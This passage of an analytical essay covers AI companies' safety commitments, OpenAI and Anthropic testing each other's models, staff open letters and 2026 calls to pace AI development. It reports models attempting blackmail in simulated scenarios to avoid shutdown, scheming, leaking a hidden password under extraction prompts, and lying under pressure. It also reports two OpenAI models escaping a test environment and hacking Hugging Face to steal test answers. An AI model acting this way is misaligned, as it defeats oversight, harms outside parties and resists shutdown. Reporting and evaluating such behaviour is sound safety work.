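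The most detailed study of the White House commitments is *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* by Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025). They divided the eight commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators and scored all 16 companies on documents the companies had published by the end of 2024. Two researchers scored each company separately and agreed on 75.6% of the 480 scores. The whole team settled the rest.

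The average score was 53%. OpenAI had the highest at 83%, followed by Anthropic at 80% and Google at 77%.

| Group | Companies | Average score |
|---|---|---|
| Frontier Model Forum members | 6 | 74.4% |
| Companies outside the Forum | 10 | 40.7% |
| Signed in July 2023 | 7 | 69.0% |
| Signed in September 2023 | 8 | 44.6% |
| Signed in July 2024 (Apple) | 1 | 13.3% |

Most members earned one of the 30 points directly for belonging to the Forum, under information sharing, but that explains only about 3 percentage points of the 34-point gap between members and other companies. The members are also among the largest and richest developers, so they might have scored well without the Forum. Signing early seems to matter less than it first appears, because six of the seven companies in the first round were Forum members by the end of 2024, and the other, Inflection, scored only 36.7%. But Inflection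 is a poor test because it had lost most of its staff to Microsoft that year.

Companies scored worst on protecting model weights, where the average was 17% and 11 of the 16 scored zero. Developers could have used a pause in 2023 to do this work, which does not require more capable models.

The scores measure what companies disclosed, which may differ from what they did. A company might protect its weights well without disclosing how. Other points were easy to earn. Companies that made no images or audio met the labelling commitment automatically, and all 16 reported their models' capabilities, which they had commercial reasons to do anyway. Wang and colleagues criticised the White House for creating no way to monitor the commitments, and recommended that companies disclose what they had changed because of them. Without that information, readers cannot tell from a high score whether a promise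 changed a company's behaviour.

Compliance with the Seoul commitments was also uneven. Soon after the February 2025 deadline, the Midas Project, a group that monitors AI companies, found that most of the original 16 signatories had not fully kept their promise. These included Meta, xAI and the French company Mistral, according to Journal of Cyber Policy's *New Report from The Midas Project Finds AI Companies Fell Short* (2025). By November 2025, eight of the 20 signatories still had not published a framework, including all three Chinese companies.

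*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) assessed the 12 published frameworks against 65 weighted criteria adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. The criteria covered how companies identify, analyse and reduce risks, and how they organise responsibility for them. It found that the frameworks' wording was often vague, which made it difficult to predict what a company would decide or to determine afterwards whether it had kept its commitments.

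### Did letters or governments bring about the promises?

The pause letter may have helped put AI safety on the political agenda, and some of its other requests, such as labelling AI-generated content and involving outside testers, overlapped with the White House commitments. But the White House had its own influence over the companies, which had reason to cooperate with officials who might later regulate them. The extinction statement cannot have started the process, because the White House called in the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Microsoft on 4 May 2023, nearly four weeks before it was published. The White House used voluntary promises again in its September 2026 accord with developers.

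According to *From Turing to Tomorrow* (2025), the safety frameworks that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind had already adopted also inspired the Seoul commitments. This gives some support to Amodei's idea of a Race to the Top, although governments did much to spread the practice. Nine of the 12 companies with frameworks by late 2025 were not among those three. Some of the nine might have written one anyway, but the summit gave all of them a common format and a deadline.

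Governments had less success in making the promises last, and the Seoul commitments carried no penalty for dropping them. In July 2026 the Future of Life Institute published new grades for AI companies' safety practices. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) reported that Anthropic came first with a C+, OpenAI and Google DeepMind each received a C, and xAI, DeepSeek and Mistral failed. The reviewers found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or dropped earlier commitments to pause if their systems approached dangerous thresholds. The institute is not a neutral judge, since it has campaigned for a pause since 2023, but Anthropic had openly removed its own commitment that February.

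## Rival developers testing and criticising each other's models

Under the Seoul commitments, each company judged its own models. In the summer of 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic tested each other's models. They later negotiated a contract for more tests, but it lapsed. Developers can also criticise a rival's model without the rival's consent, as researchers at OpenAI and Anthropic did in July 2025 when xAI released Grok 4.

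### What OpenAI and Anthropic tested in 2025

OpenAI and Anthropic ran their internal safety tests on each other's publicly available models in June and July 2025 and both published their results on 27 August. OpenAI (2025) tested Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4. Anthropic tested GPT-4o, GPT-4.1, o3 and o4-mini, the models behind ChatGPT at the time.

The testers worked through an API, the connection that customers' software uses to send requests to a model, so neither company had to hand over its model weights. Each company also relaxed some of the safeguards around its models, which would otherwise have interfered with tests of what the models themselves would do.

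| Test | Run by | Claude models | OpenAI's models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Obeying the developer when a user disagrees | OpenAI | Best results | o3 slightly behind, the others further back |
| Keeping a password secret | OpenAI | Both perfect | o3 perfect |
| Resisting jailbreaks (prompts designed to defeat a model's safety training) | OpenAI | Weaker | o3 and o4-mini stronger |
| Answering factual questions without web access | OpenAI | Declined up to 70% | o3 and o4-mini answered more, with more false statements |
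| Avoiding scheming | OpenAI | Sonnet 4 among the best, Opus 4 weaker | o3 among the best, o4-mini weak |
| Refusing to help with misuse | Anthropic | Better than most of OpenAI's | o3 strong, the other three weaker |

In the password test, OpenAI hid a password in the instructions that a developer gives a model before a conversation starts, then tried to trick the model into revealing it. One prompt asked for a poem whose first letters spelled out the password, and Opus 4 wrote one that spelled "mushroom" instead. OpenAI also ran a separate test with different secrets and trickier prompts. The Claude models also did very well on this test, but in one case Opus 4 recognised the attack and concluded that it should return nothing, then printed the secret in its explanation of why.

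Anthropic's report, *Findings from a Pilot Anthropic—OpenAI Alignment Evaluation Exercise*, concluded that no model was egregiously misaligned. But every model sometimes attempted blackmail in simulated scenarios to avoid being shut down. GPT-4o, GPT-4.1 and o4-mini were more willing than the Claude models to help with harmful requests. Techzine's *Anthropic and OpenAI publish joint alignment tests* (2025) cites detailed instructions for making drugs as an example of such help.

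Anthropic found o3 better aligned than its own Opus 4 on most of the measures it used, and OpenAI reported that Claude followed the developer's instructions better than OpenAI's models did. Each company published some results that favoured its competitor, which makes it less likely that either chose its tests just to make its own models look better.

The scores are still a poor basis for ranking the companies. OpenAI's testers had developed some of the prompts by attacking OpenAI's own models, then reused them on Claude, which may have had different weaknesses. The automatic grader also made mistakes, and once OpenAI allowed for them, Claude performed about as well as o3 in one jailbreak test. OpenAI warned against sweeping conclusions and pointed out that the tests were deliberately difficult, so they did not measure how often the models misbehave in ordinary use.

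### Did the tests change anything?

OpenAI said Anthropic had found several areas for improvement, which broadly matched OpenAI's existing research priorities. It pointed to GPT-5, which it said was less sycophantic (less inclined to flatter users or agree with their mistakes) and harder to misuse. But OpenAI released GPT-5 on 7 August, only weeks after the tests, so most of that work must have started before them. OpenAI did not attribute any particular improvement to Anthropic's findings, and Anthropic has not publicly linked any change in Claude to OpenAI's tests.

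The exercise was more clearly useful for improving the tests. Anthropic tested unusual scenarios, such as whistleblowing and bizarre behaviour, that OpenAI's tests had not emphasised. OpenAI also re-examined some of its evaluations as a result, and concluded that shared tools and standards would make future rounds easier.

OpenAI and Anthropic were both open to repeating the exercise, which OpenAI called "a valuable path to evaluate safety at an industry level". For *OpenAI co-founder calls for AI labs to safety-test rival models*, Zeff (2025) interviewed OpenAI co-founder Wojciech Zaremba, who argued for more such collaboration, and Anthropic researcher Nicholas Carlini, who wanted it to happen more regularly. Neither company announced a date for another round.

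Shortly after the tests, Anthropic revoked another OpenAI team's access to Claude, alleging that OpenAI had broken its terms of service, which forbid customers to use Claude to build competing products. Zaremba told Zeff that the decision was unrelated to the safety tests. The two companies still published their findings together a few weeks later.

### The contract that lapsed in 2026

In September 2026 The Information's *OpenAI and Anthropic Neared Deal to Stress-Test Each Other’s AI* revealed that the companies had tried to make a more formal arrangement. A Chinese summary of that article, 华尔街见闻's *报道：OpenAI和Anthropic正在洽谈相互进行压力测试*, gives the proposed terms, which came from people familiar with the talks:

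- **Legal force.** The agreement would have been binding. The companies and their lawyers discussed it earlier in 2026.
- **Purpose.** Each company would run a series of tests on the other's models to find vulnerabilities or potential dangers.
- **Access.** Each would get API access to models the other already sold, but not to unreleased ones.
- **Data.** Each promised not to keep the other's data during testing.

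These terms would not have let either company inspect a new model before its release, so neither could have prevented a dangerous release. Any paying customer could also get much of the same access. The contract would mainly have added permission to run the tests and an obligation to allow them, which would have protected the testers from the kind of dispute Anthropic and OpenAI had in 2025.

Nobody involved has publicly explained why the deal collapsed. In *OpenAI and Anthropic Almost Agreed to Test Each Other's AI*, Ehsan (2026) relied on a podcast's summary of the reporting. According to that summary, the companies reached the contract stage and then abandoned the deal "for unknown reasons". Ehsan, an investment writer, suggested trade secrets, copying and legal liability as obstacles. These are plausible, but they are Ehsan's analysis and not an account from the negotiators.

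It is also unclear whether the companies have tried again. The headline of the Chinese summary implies that talks were still under way, but its text describes discussions earlier in the year. In mid-September, OpenAI said it was working with Anthropic and Google DeepMind on steps to address AI safety, according to Claims Journal's *OpenAI Says It's Working With Anthropic, Google on AI Safety* (2026). That work is broader than a testing contract, and there is no public sign that the two companies have revived theirs. The three have since pursued a joint standards body, which they hoped to launch by early 2027, according to The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape*.

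### Rival researchers' criticism of Grok 4

xAI released Grok 4 on 9 July 2025 without a safety report. Developers usually publish one with a major model, often called a system card or model card, to describe how they tested it and what they found. The day before, xAI's Grok chatbot had posted antisemitic messages on X and praised Hitler, so its safety was already under scrutiny.

Boaz Barak, a safety researcher at OpenAI, wrote on X in mid-July that xAI's handling of safety was "completely irresponsible". He said he had hesitated to comment because he worked for a competitor, but that his objection was not about competition. He pointed out that without a report, outsiders could not tell what safety training Grok 4 had received. Samuel Marks, a safety researcher at Anthropic, called the release "reckless". He conceded that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google had problems with their own release practices,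 but said they at least tested their models and documented the results.

He had to make this concession because Google had taken weeks to publish a model card after releasing Gemini 2.5 Pro that March, and OpenAI had released GPT-4.1 in April without a safety report, arguing that it was not a frontier model. Critics could therefore accuse the researchers of holding xAI to a standard that their own employers had not always met. But xAI could still answer the researchers simply by publishing its tests.

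Dan Hendrycks, a safety adviser to xAI, said that the company had tested Grok 4 for dangerous capabilities. On 20 August, six weeks after the release, xAI published a model card with results on subjects such as biological weapons, hacking and deception. On one test of whether a model lies under pressure, Grok 4 was dishonest 43% of the time. In a risk management framework with the same date, xAI set a very lenient limit of 50% for that test. Still, critics could now dispute a published figure.

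European law may also explain the timing. On 31 July xAI said it would sign the safety chapter of the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI, and legal duties for new models took effect on 2 August. The code requires a safety framework, so it may well explain that document. It explains the model card less well, because companies have to report on their models mainly to the EU's AI Office rather than to the public. The law also gave companies until August 2027 to comply for models already on the market, such as Grok 4.

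The criticism probably contributed to xAI's decision to publish the card, or at least to its timing. xAI acted within about five weeks and supplied what the researchers had said was missing. However, it did not credit them, and the scandal over Grok's antisemitic posts gave it a separate reason to reassure customers. If xAI had already run the tests, publishing the results would also have taken little effort, so even modest pressure could have been enough.

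The change lasted for at least the next few releases. xAI published model cards when it launched Grok 4 Fast in September and Grok 4.1 in November. It still received a failing grade in the Future of Life Institute's July 2026 assessment. Public criticism seems to have improved what xAI disclosed, but there is much less evidence that it made the models safer.

### Why testing is easier to agree on than slowing down

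A company that lets a rival test a released model gives up some staff time and risks embarrassment, but it can keep selling the model and training the next one. The rival's researchers may also find flaws that the company's own have missed, so it can benefit immediately, whereas a company that slows down development benefits only if others slow down too.

In the invented example from earlier, suppose Alder gains 3 points if Birch tests its model in good faith, loses 1 if Birch just looks for material to embarrass it, and gets 0 if Alder refuses the test. If *p* is the probability that Birch acts in good faith, opening the model is worth 3*p* − (1 − *p*), which is positive when *p* is above 25%. This is a lower threshold than for pacing, where Alder needed to be 57% sure of Birch.

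Companies can also verify mutual tests more easily than a slowdown in a rival's secret research, because each knows whether it received access and whether the other delivered a report. OpenAI and Anthropic published at the same time, so neither had to expose its faults first.

These advantages are greatest for models already on sale. In July 2026, Musk proposed the more demanding step of having rivals review advanced models before release, with government intervention only as a last resort (Quiroz-Gutierrez, *Musk says frontier AI models should face peer review from rival labs*). Musk also suggested that the leading companies hold a call every few weeks to discuss safety and security.

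He repeated the idea at a conference in September, saying that companies should stop grading their own homework. *马斯克质疑AI巨头自相矛盾* (澎湃新闻, 2026) reports that he thought such reviews could start quickly because they did not require a new regulator. He said xAI, OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and leading Chinese developers could take part. Mustafa Suleyman of Microsoft called testing between rivals "the smartest safety idea in months".

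Reviews by a rival before release could stop a dangerous model from reaching the public, which neither the 2025 exercise nor the lapsed contract could have done. But they would be much harder to arrange. The rival would learn what a company was about to launch and could delay the launch by raising an alarm, so the companies would need rules on how long a review could take and who would settle disagreements.

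### What still blocks mutual testing

**Trade secrets and copying.** A tester learns where a rival's model is strong and where its safeguards fail. It can also train a cheaper model to imitate the rival model's answers, which is called distillation. The lapsed contract's promise not to keep data might have reduced this risk, but a tester may need to keep some answers as evidence for its findings. If Alder expected to lose 9 points instead of 1 from a dishonest test, it would have to be more than 75% sure of Birch's good faith.

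Testers need models with some safeguards relaxed, which are the versions a criminal would most like to use. If the model is unreleased, a leak could also expose capabilities the developer has not yet learned to control. The tested company therefore has to trust its rival's security as well as its motives.

Some developers lack that kind of trust in each other. OpenAI decided to stop supplying its models to the coding assistant Cursor after Musk's SpaceX bought it for $60 billion. The Information's *OpenAI Pulls Its AI Models From SpaceX-Owned Cursor* reported that OpenAI cited alleged contract violations by Musk's companies X and xAI. OpenAI would have to overcome the same distrust before giving xAI a model with fewer safeguards.

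Companies can use safety results to sell products. In its report on the 2025 exercise, OpenAI described Anthropic's findings as "external validation" of its reasoning models and promoted the improvements in GPT-5. The promotion was fairly mild, and OpenAI also published the comparisons that favoured Claude. But a company preparing to sell shares might worry that a rival would publicise a bad score without the caveats, especially if the score came from a faulty grader. An agreement could let the tested company check the results and reply in the same document, but should not let it veto publication.

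Musk argued that if a company released a model after a rival had warned about it, its liability "would be enormous". That would give the warning some force even without a regulator. But it would also give a company's lawyers a reason to advise against the tests, since without a warning there would be no record of the company ignoring one. Ehsan concluded that mutual testing almost certainly cannot remain voluntary, and that a rule for every company would remove the advantage of staying out. Companies do sometimes volunteer, as they did in 2025, but that exercise covered models already on sale, so a warning could not have complicated the decision to release them.

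Independent testers would avoid some of these conflicts, because they have no competing model to improve or advertise. OpenAI's report recommended that bodies such as the US and UK government AI testing institutes help standardise evaluations. An evaluator embedded at a developer could also examine unreleased models without passing their secrets to a competitor. Rivals would still be useful for designing the tests, since few outsiders have as much experience of how frontier models fail.

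## Letters signed by staff across rival companies

The researchers who criticised Grok 4 in 2025 spoke as individuals. In 2026, employees of competing developers began signing the same letters. Google and OpenAI staff supported Anthropic in February, during its dispute with the Pentagon. In July, more than a thousand people at the leading companies asked the US government to help prepare ways of slowing AI development.

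### Anthropic's dispute and the February letter

Anthropic supplied Claude to the American military but ruled out its use for mass surveillance inside the United States and for fully autonomous weapons, which choose and attack targets with no person involved. The Department of War wanted permission for "any lawful use". In *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War* (2026), Amodei replied that the law had not caught up with AI. The government can already buy records of Americans' movements and web browsing without a warrant, and AI could turn them into a full picture of anyone's life. Amodei also thought current models were too unreliable to control weapons alone.

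The department threatened to stop using Claude and to label Anthropic a "supply chain risk". It also threatened to use the Defense Production Act to make the company remove its safeguards. Amodei refused on 26 February.

The Pentagon was also negotiating with Google and OpenAI, and xAI had already agreed to classified work. Google and OpenAI employees responded with an open letter, "We Will Not Be Divided". Engadget's *Google and OpenAI employees sign open letter in ‘solidarity’ with Anthropic* quotes their request that the two companies' leaders "put aside their differences and stand together" in refusing to allow the same two uses. The signatories thought the Pentagon was exploiting each company's fear that another would give in. They wrote, in a passage quoted by the blogger Manton Reece, that this "only works if none of us know where the others stand", so they tried to make that common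 knowledge.

Early on, The Decoder counted nearly 50 signatories from OpenAI and 175 from Google. The total approached 900 by 10 March. About half of the first 450 stayed anonymous, but all were verified as current employees. The organisers said they had no ties to any AI company. More than 100 Google AI employees wrote separately to Jeff Dean, the company's chief scientist, asking Google to adopt Anthropic's limits.

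### What OpenAI and Google did

On Friday 27 February, Altman told OpenAI's staff in a memo that the company would draw the same red lines as Anthropic. Later that day, President Trump ordered federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's technology. Altman then told a staff meeting that an agreement with the Pentagon was emerging, and he announced it a few hours later (Goldman, 2026, *OpenAI strikes a deal with the Pentagon*).

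OpenAI published part of the contract the next day in *Our agreement with the Department of War* (2026). The contract allowed "all lawful purposes", the kind of wording Anthropic had rejected. OpenAI argued that its red lines would still hold because it would run the models in the cloud, control their safeguards and keep its own security-cleared staff involved. However, the clause on autonomous weapons applied only where law or department policy already required human control. OpenAI also asked the department to offer every developer the same terms, and opposed the "supply chain risk" label.

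The companies had never agreed which contract terms they would all refuse, so Altman could say that he shared the employees' red lines and still sign. The department had also rewarded the company that signed and punished the one that didn't, and knowing that a rival's staff share your views does little to offset that. Jonathan Iwry of the Wharton School said that the companies had let the administration play them off against one another (Nolan, 2026, *Sam Altman says OpenAI is renegotiating with the Pentagon*).

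OpenAI changed the contract after protests. Altman admitted that the deal "looked opportunistic and sloppy", and on 2 March the company published new wording that ruled out intentional surveillance of Americans, including through data bought from commercial sellers. This covered the loophole Amodei had described. The department's intelligence agencies would need a separate agreement to use OpenAI's services. Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law & AI called the surveillance terms a significant improvement, but pointed out that they did not address autonomous weapons. SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI revises Pentagon contract to address surveillance concerns* (2026) cited reporting that the two sides had not formally signed the revision as of 3 March.

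Employees probably contributed to this change. Many had signed the letter, and some criticised the deal publicly. Customers were protesting too, and Claude rose to the top of Apple's App Store. OpenAI lost little by making the change, because it kept the contract and the department accepted the new wording within days.

When Anthropic sued over the "supply chain risk" label in March, more than 30 OpenAI and Google DeepMind employees, including Dean, filed a brief supporting the company. Caitlin Kalinowski, who led OpenAI's hardware and robotics work, resigned over the Pentagon deal, according to Nolan's *Google and OpenAI employees back Anthropic in a legal fight* (2026).

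Google's leaders conceded less. Bloomberg's *Google Staff Urge Pichai to Refuse Classified Military AI Work* (2026) reported on 27 April that hundreds of the company's AI researchers had asked its chief executive, Sundar Pichai, to turn down classified work. Google signed an amended contract the same day, according to Bloomberg's *Google Signs Deal to Allow AI in Classified Military Work* (2026). The contract allowed any lawful use. It advised against using Google's AI for domestic mass surveillance or for autonomous weapons without proper human supervision, but legal experts thought this advice did not bind the department. Google also agreed to adjust its safety filters at the government's request. Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, a Cambridge researcher, judged the terms "strictly weaker" than OpenAI's on the available evidence.

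Protests had worked better at Google in 2018. After thousands of employees objected to Project Maven, which used AI to analyse drone footage, the company decided not to renew the contract. Amazon and Microsoft then took over the work, so the protest did not stop it. A letter signed by staff at several companies is meant to prevent rivals from stepping in like this.

In *Employee revolt once forced Google to back off on military contracts* (2026), Nolan reports that current and former employees thought they had lost influence since then. Layoffs had made people more cautious, and Google had closed many of the internal mailing lists they used to organise. By April 2026, OpenAI, xAI and several other companies had accepted similar terms, so a refusal would have left Google and Anthropic almost alone.

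### June: who should set the pace?

The July statement followed a public discussion between OpenAI and Anthropic about slowing down. On 2 June OpenAI argued in *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) that decisions about the pace of AI "should not be left to any one lab, company, or special interest group". It wanted a federal agency to test the most capable models before release and to measure progress towards recursive self-improvement. The agency would advise developers but could not block a release.

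Two days later, Anthropic called for a way to pause that developers could verify, and made its promise to slow down if others did. It argued that one company could pause immediately, but that this would mainly change who was in front. A useful pause would need several well-funded developers, in more than one country, to stop under the same conditions. Anthropic promised to research how to verify such a pause and to organise discussions with policymakers and other companies.

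The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Anthropic urges industry coordination to allow for a 'pause' in AI development* presented OpenAI's plan as a rival approach, but OpenAI had published first, so its plan was not a reply. The two positions were also compatible, since governments could decide when to slow down and developers could help build the means of checking.

OpenAI's leaders came closer to answering on 8 June. In *Built for broad benefit* (2026), Altman and Pachocki supported an international organisation that could coordinate action, "including slowing frontier development when needed". They also aimed to have AI systems doing a significant fraction of OpenAI's research by March 2028. On 1 July Altman proposed an American-led forum to set safety standards, according to SiliconANGLE's *Sam Altman calls for US-led international forum to set global AI standards* (2026).

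### The attack on Hugging Face

On 21 July OpenAI disclosed that GPT-5.6 Sol, which it had just released, and a stronger research model that it had not released had escaped a test environment during a cybersecurity evaluation. They broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data, to steal the answers to the test. Altman called it "a significant security incident", as Fatimah (2026) reported in *OpenAI says its AI model went rogue and hacked startup*.

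Hugging Face detected and contained the intrusion days before OpenAI traced it to its own models, according to Nolan's *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta* (2026). OpenAI then deactivated the unreleased model and restricted access to it. Several outside experts thought the episode might have reached the "critical" level of risk at which OpenAI had promised to pause development, though the company has not confirmed this.

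People drew different lessons from the attack. Hugging Face's chief executive, Clem Delangue, told Axios (*OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models*, 2026) that no company working in secret would solve AI safety, and that defenders everywhere needed broad access to AI. The policy group ARI (2026) called the incident a clear warning shot in a letter to Trump. People who already worried about self-improving AI took it to show that a leading developer could lose control of a model during its own tests.

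### What the July statement asked for

Employees of the leading developers published *Pacing the Frontier* a week later, on 28 July. They warned that automated AI research might accelerate "beyond our ability to understand or control the resulting systems". They asked the US government to support an international effort to build the "technical and governance tools" for pacing it, but did not ask any company to slow down yet.

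The Next Web's *1,134 AI insiders just asked Washington for a way to slow AI* gives the number of signatories on the first day. It reached 1,224 the next day, and 1,324 by 2 August, according to Willison (2026), in *Open letters about AI development*. On the first evening, Andrew Trask compared the names with the number of employees each company had on LinkedIn. Zvi Mowshowitz reported his figures:

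| Company | Share who signed | Staff on LinkedIn | Signatories |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 9.8% | 5,567 | 546 |
| OpenAI | 3.3% | 10,473 | 350 |
| Google DeepMind | 1.9% | 10,219 | 199 |

Anthropic had about a fifth of these employees, but its staff accounted for half the signatures. The shares are rough because LinkedIn profiles are an imperfect staff list. The shares also don't show how many people disagreed with the statement, since someone who didn't sign may not have seen it or may have feared trouble at work.

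Support was much stronger among senior researchers. The chief scientists of OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta (Pachocki, Kaplan and Shengjia Zhao) signed *Pacing the Frontier*, as did Amodei and three of his co-founders besides Kaplan. Other signatories included Mark Chen, OpenAI's chief research officer; Anca Dragan, who leads AI safety and alignment at Google; and Boaz Barak, who had criticised xAI over Grok 4.

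OpenAI and Anthropic endorsed the statement as companies. Zvi noticed that SpaceXAI was the one conspicuous absence. Its staff's silence matters because developers that agree to pace themselves need to know what every strong competitor will do.

### How staff can influence their employers

Developers compete for a small number of experienced researchers. If several resign together, a company loses time and hard-to-replace knowledge. In the earlier invented example, this would be one of the losses Birch risks by racing. A threat to leave is most convincing when the staff have somewhere to go. OpenAI's employees had an offer from Microsoft when they signed a letter demanding Altman's return in 2023. A reader of Zvi's post cited that letter as one that worked because it put pressure on management.

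A researcher who leaves one company for an equally reckless rival may only speed up the rival. So resignations do most to slow a race if people move to a more careful company or stop doing the work altogether. A joint letter can help by showing employees which rivals have staff who share their concerns.

Signatures can also reveal agreement that people have kept to themselves. Suppose 100 researchers at Birch all want to delay a model for outside testing, but each will say so only if at least 20 colleagues do too. Nobody speaks, so Birch's leaders see no dissent. If an organiser collects names privately and publishes them only once there are 21, everyone can sign safely. This is a small assurance contract, like the conditional promises between companies.

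The July signatories did not threaten to leave or ask anything of their employers, and some of them ran the companies. OpenAI also helped word the statement. The statement is therefore good evidence that people at rival companies agreed, but not that employees forced their leaders to act. The February letter tested staff influence more directly, because its signatories asked executives to refuse something the government wanted.

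Zvi expects AI employees to lose their leverage over time and urged them to speak up soon. Their leverage may shrink because AI systems will do more of the research, the trend these employees were worried about, making it easier for a company to replace those who object.

### Did the statement understate the danger?

Nate Soares, who leads the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that warns of extinction from AI, welcomed the statement but thought it far too mild. The signatories began by saying that a much better future is "not guaranteed". Soares replied that experts disagree about whether AI has a 2–20% or a 90% chance of destroying civilisation. He argued that if engineers disagreed that way about a bridge, the authorities would close it at once.

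He also objected to the signatories' phrase "emerging risks", which could mean either today's security failures or the replacement of humanity. In his view, their references to security measures and oversight made the problem sound manageable by ordinary methods. He wanted them to ask for "the option to stop before automated AI research accelerates out of control".

Zvi agreed with much of this and preferred Soares's sentence, but he thought the word "stop" would have lost many signatories. He defended "pace" as a strong choice because people could support preparing for a slowdown without deciding whether one was already necessary. He also thought the signatories mentioned existing government monitoring to appeal to the White House, whereas Soares saw this as an attempt to look in control.

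Signatories' comments suggest that Zvi was right about the trade-off. Leo Gao of OpenAI wrote that developers must coordinate to slow down the race. His colleague Dean Ball did not know whether a slowdown would ever be necessary, but thought it negligent not to have a plan. Another OpenAI employee signed despite opposing any stop. A stronger text would probably have lost at least that last signature.

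Still, Soares identified a drawback of mild wording. A joint statement creates common knowledge only of its contents. A developer could learn from this one that staff at rival companies want the option of pacing, but not when they would use it or how much danger they would accept first. The signatories also left out the details of any intervention, which Zvi thought sensible in a short statement.

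### Zuckerberg's opposition and the open-weights letter

The economist Christian Catalini criticised the statement, asking why China would wait if American companies slowed down. Steven Sinofsky, a former Microsoft executive, wrote that the companies "could just stop". That overlooks the statement's main argument, that a company stopping alone would fall behind. His criticism is fairer when applied to smaller steps that executives could have taken without waiting for the government. Other critics suspected the large developers of wanting rules that would keep out competitors.

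Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, set out a different vision on the day his chief scientist's signature appeared. Washington Examiner's *Zuckerberg frames AI superintelligence as the great democratizer* (2026) describes an article in which he argued for spreading the technology widely instead of restricting it to a few institutions. He expanded on this in Meta's *The Future is for Everyone*, published on 10 August. He thought delaying American models by even a month could endanger the country's lead, and that many competing AI systems would keep each other in check.

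Zuckerberg based his case on Meta's mission of "putting power in people's hands", so Meta could cite that mission to reject an appeal to hold back. But he wrote that developers should coordinate and adjust if a self-improving AI showed signs of harmful behaviour. He did not say who would judge when the behaviour was harmful enough to act on. He also proposed giving the government early versions of models during training, so that it could fix weaknesses in important systems without delaying the models' release. He was writing three weeks after OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face attack, and evidently did not think the attack justified slowing down.

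Another industry letter, *Open Weights and American AI Leadership*, had appeared on 24 July, four days before *Pacing the Frontier*. Nvidia's copy lists 25 original signatories, including Nvidia, Microsoft, Meta and Hugging Face. They urged policymakers to support open-weight models, arguing that closed models can also fail or be misused, that relying on a few of them creates single points of failure, and that open weights let many more researchers look for faults. They also defended distillation as a normal technique.

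Google and OpenAI joined over the following weekend, although they sell mostly closed models, Axios reported in *Big Tech lines up in support of open-weight AI* (2026). By 2 August, 235 companies and organisations had signed, but Anthropic had not. Anthropic replied that it had never advocated a ban on open weights but wanted a crackdown on large-scale distillation. It also warned that criminals could misuse powerful models and that authoritarian governments might build stronger ones than America's.

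A company could consistently support both letters, as OpenAI did, because one was about who can use AI and the other was about how fast it improves. But their aims conflict if open models come close to the frontier. Nobody can recall weights that people have already downloaded, and anyone with enough computing power can develop them further, so an agreement among a few large developers would control less of the field.

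### What government and companies did in August

The White House met AI companies on 4 August to discuss a voluntary framework for testing models' cybersecurity risks, according to *Trump meets AI giants, Senate Dems decry ‘unpredictable’ governance* (Gioino, 2026). The framework grew out of an executive order of 2 June, so the meeting was not a response to the statement. The framework also dealt with reviewing new models before release, whereas the signatories were most concerned about AI research inside the companies.

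Officials told the companies that they would not publish the framework. Semafor's *White House's AI framework close-hold fuels industry concerns* (2026) reported fears that developers who had not seen it would not take part. In a letter that month, senators asked for public rules set in law (U.S. Senate, 2026). On 9 September a coalition was still asking Trump to release the text, in a letter published by ARI. Secret rules do little to build trust between competitors, because a company cannot easily tell what its rivals have agreed to.

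The administration had already shown that it could delay particular models. It had made Anthropic suspend two models for several weeks under export controls, and OpenAI had to postpone the full release of GPT-5.6. But the administration had long opposed international AI governance because it thought this would hold America back against China. By early September there was no public sign of the international effort the employees requested.

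Representative Ted Lieu linked the statement to his proposed bill for an AI "kill switch". OpenAI has urged Congress to pass mandatory national rules before it adjourns, including shared measures of progress towards recursive self-improvement. Such measures would be one of the tools needed for pacing, but OpenAI had proposed them in June, before the statement.

In August, OpenAI put its new security restrictions on Astra, but its total computing power for the affected type of training hardly fell. That same month, Meta said it planned to release the weights of Muse Spark 1.2, its most advanced model on the market, according to Fortune (2026). No developers announced in August that they were slowing down because of the statement, which had not asked them to. Amodei asked for a slowdown in September.

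## The September 2026 call to slow down and what each company did next

In July, staff at the leading companies had asked only for the means to slow AI down. In an essay published on 12 September 2026, Amodei asked the industry to start slowing down, and the heads of three rival developers publicly agreed that day. Within three weeks, OpenAI had shelved a new model and six companies had signed a safety accord with President Trump. But Amodei's appeal is only one of several possible causes, because the companies had begun talking before the essay came out and an election was approaching.

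### From a resignation to three endorsements

On Tuesday 8 September, Jacob Coxon announced that he had resigned from Anthropic after three years. He had previously worked at OpenAI, and he wrote on X that both companies were "racing straight to self-improving superintelligence and gambling with our lives". About 100 million people saw his posts, according to Fortune's *'Gambling with our lives'* (2026). Because Coxon had only just left, his warning was less likely to be out of date, as former employees' warnings often are.

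Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, replied that many researchers at both companies do believe AI could kill everyone. He put the chance of this happening within ten years at more than 10%, according to *OpenAI's Sam Altman hints at pact with other AI companies* (Oreskovic, 2026).

Altman was already considering a slowdown. That week he told OpenAI's staff that the company might slow its most advanced work, perhaps together with other developers, but that it was unclear whether all of them would agree. On Friday Fortune's editor asked him why he did not meet with Amodei, Musk and Hassabis to make a plan. "I think that will happen," he replied, and declined to reveal private discussions. He also said OpenAI could not push capabilities much further without more progress on monitoring, understanding and aligning its models.

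Berkowitz (2026), in *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes*, gives the order of events on Saturday 12 September, in US Eastern time:

- **10 a.m.** Amodei published *We Must Pace the Frontier*, an essay of about 3,800 words.
- **11 a.m.** Musk quoted it on X and wrote, "Dario is right."
- **12.30 p.m.** Altman wrote that he agreed with Amodei about the need to pace the frontier.
- **7 p.m.** Hassabis wrote that the direction was correct, though the details "need working through".

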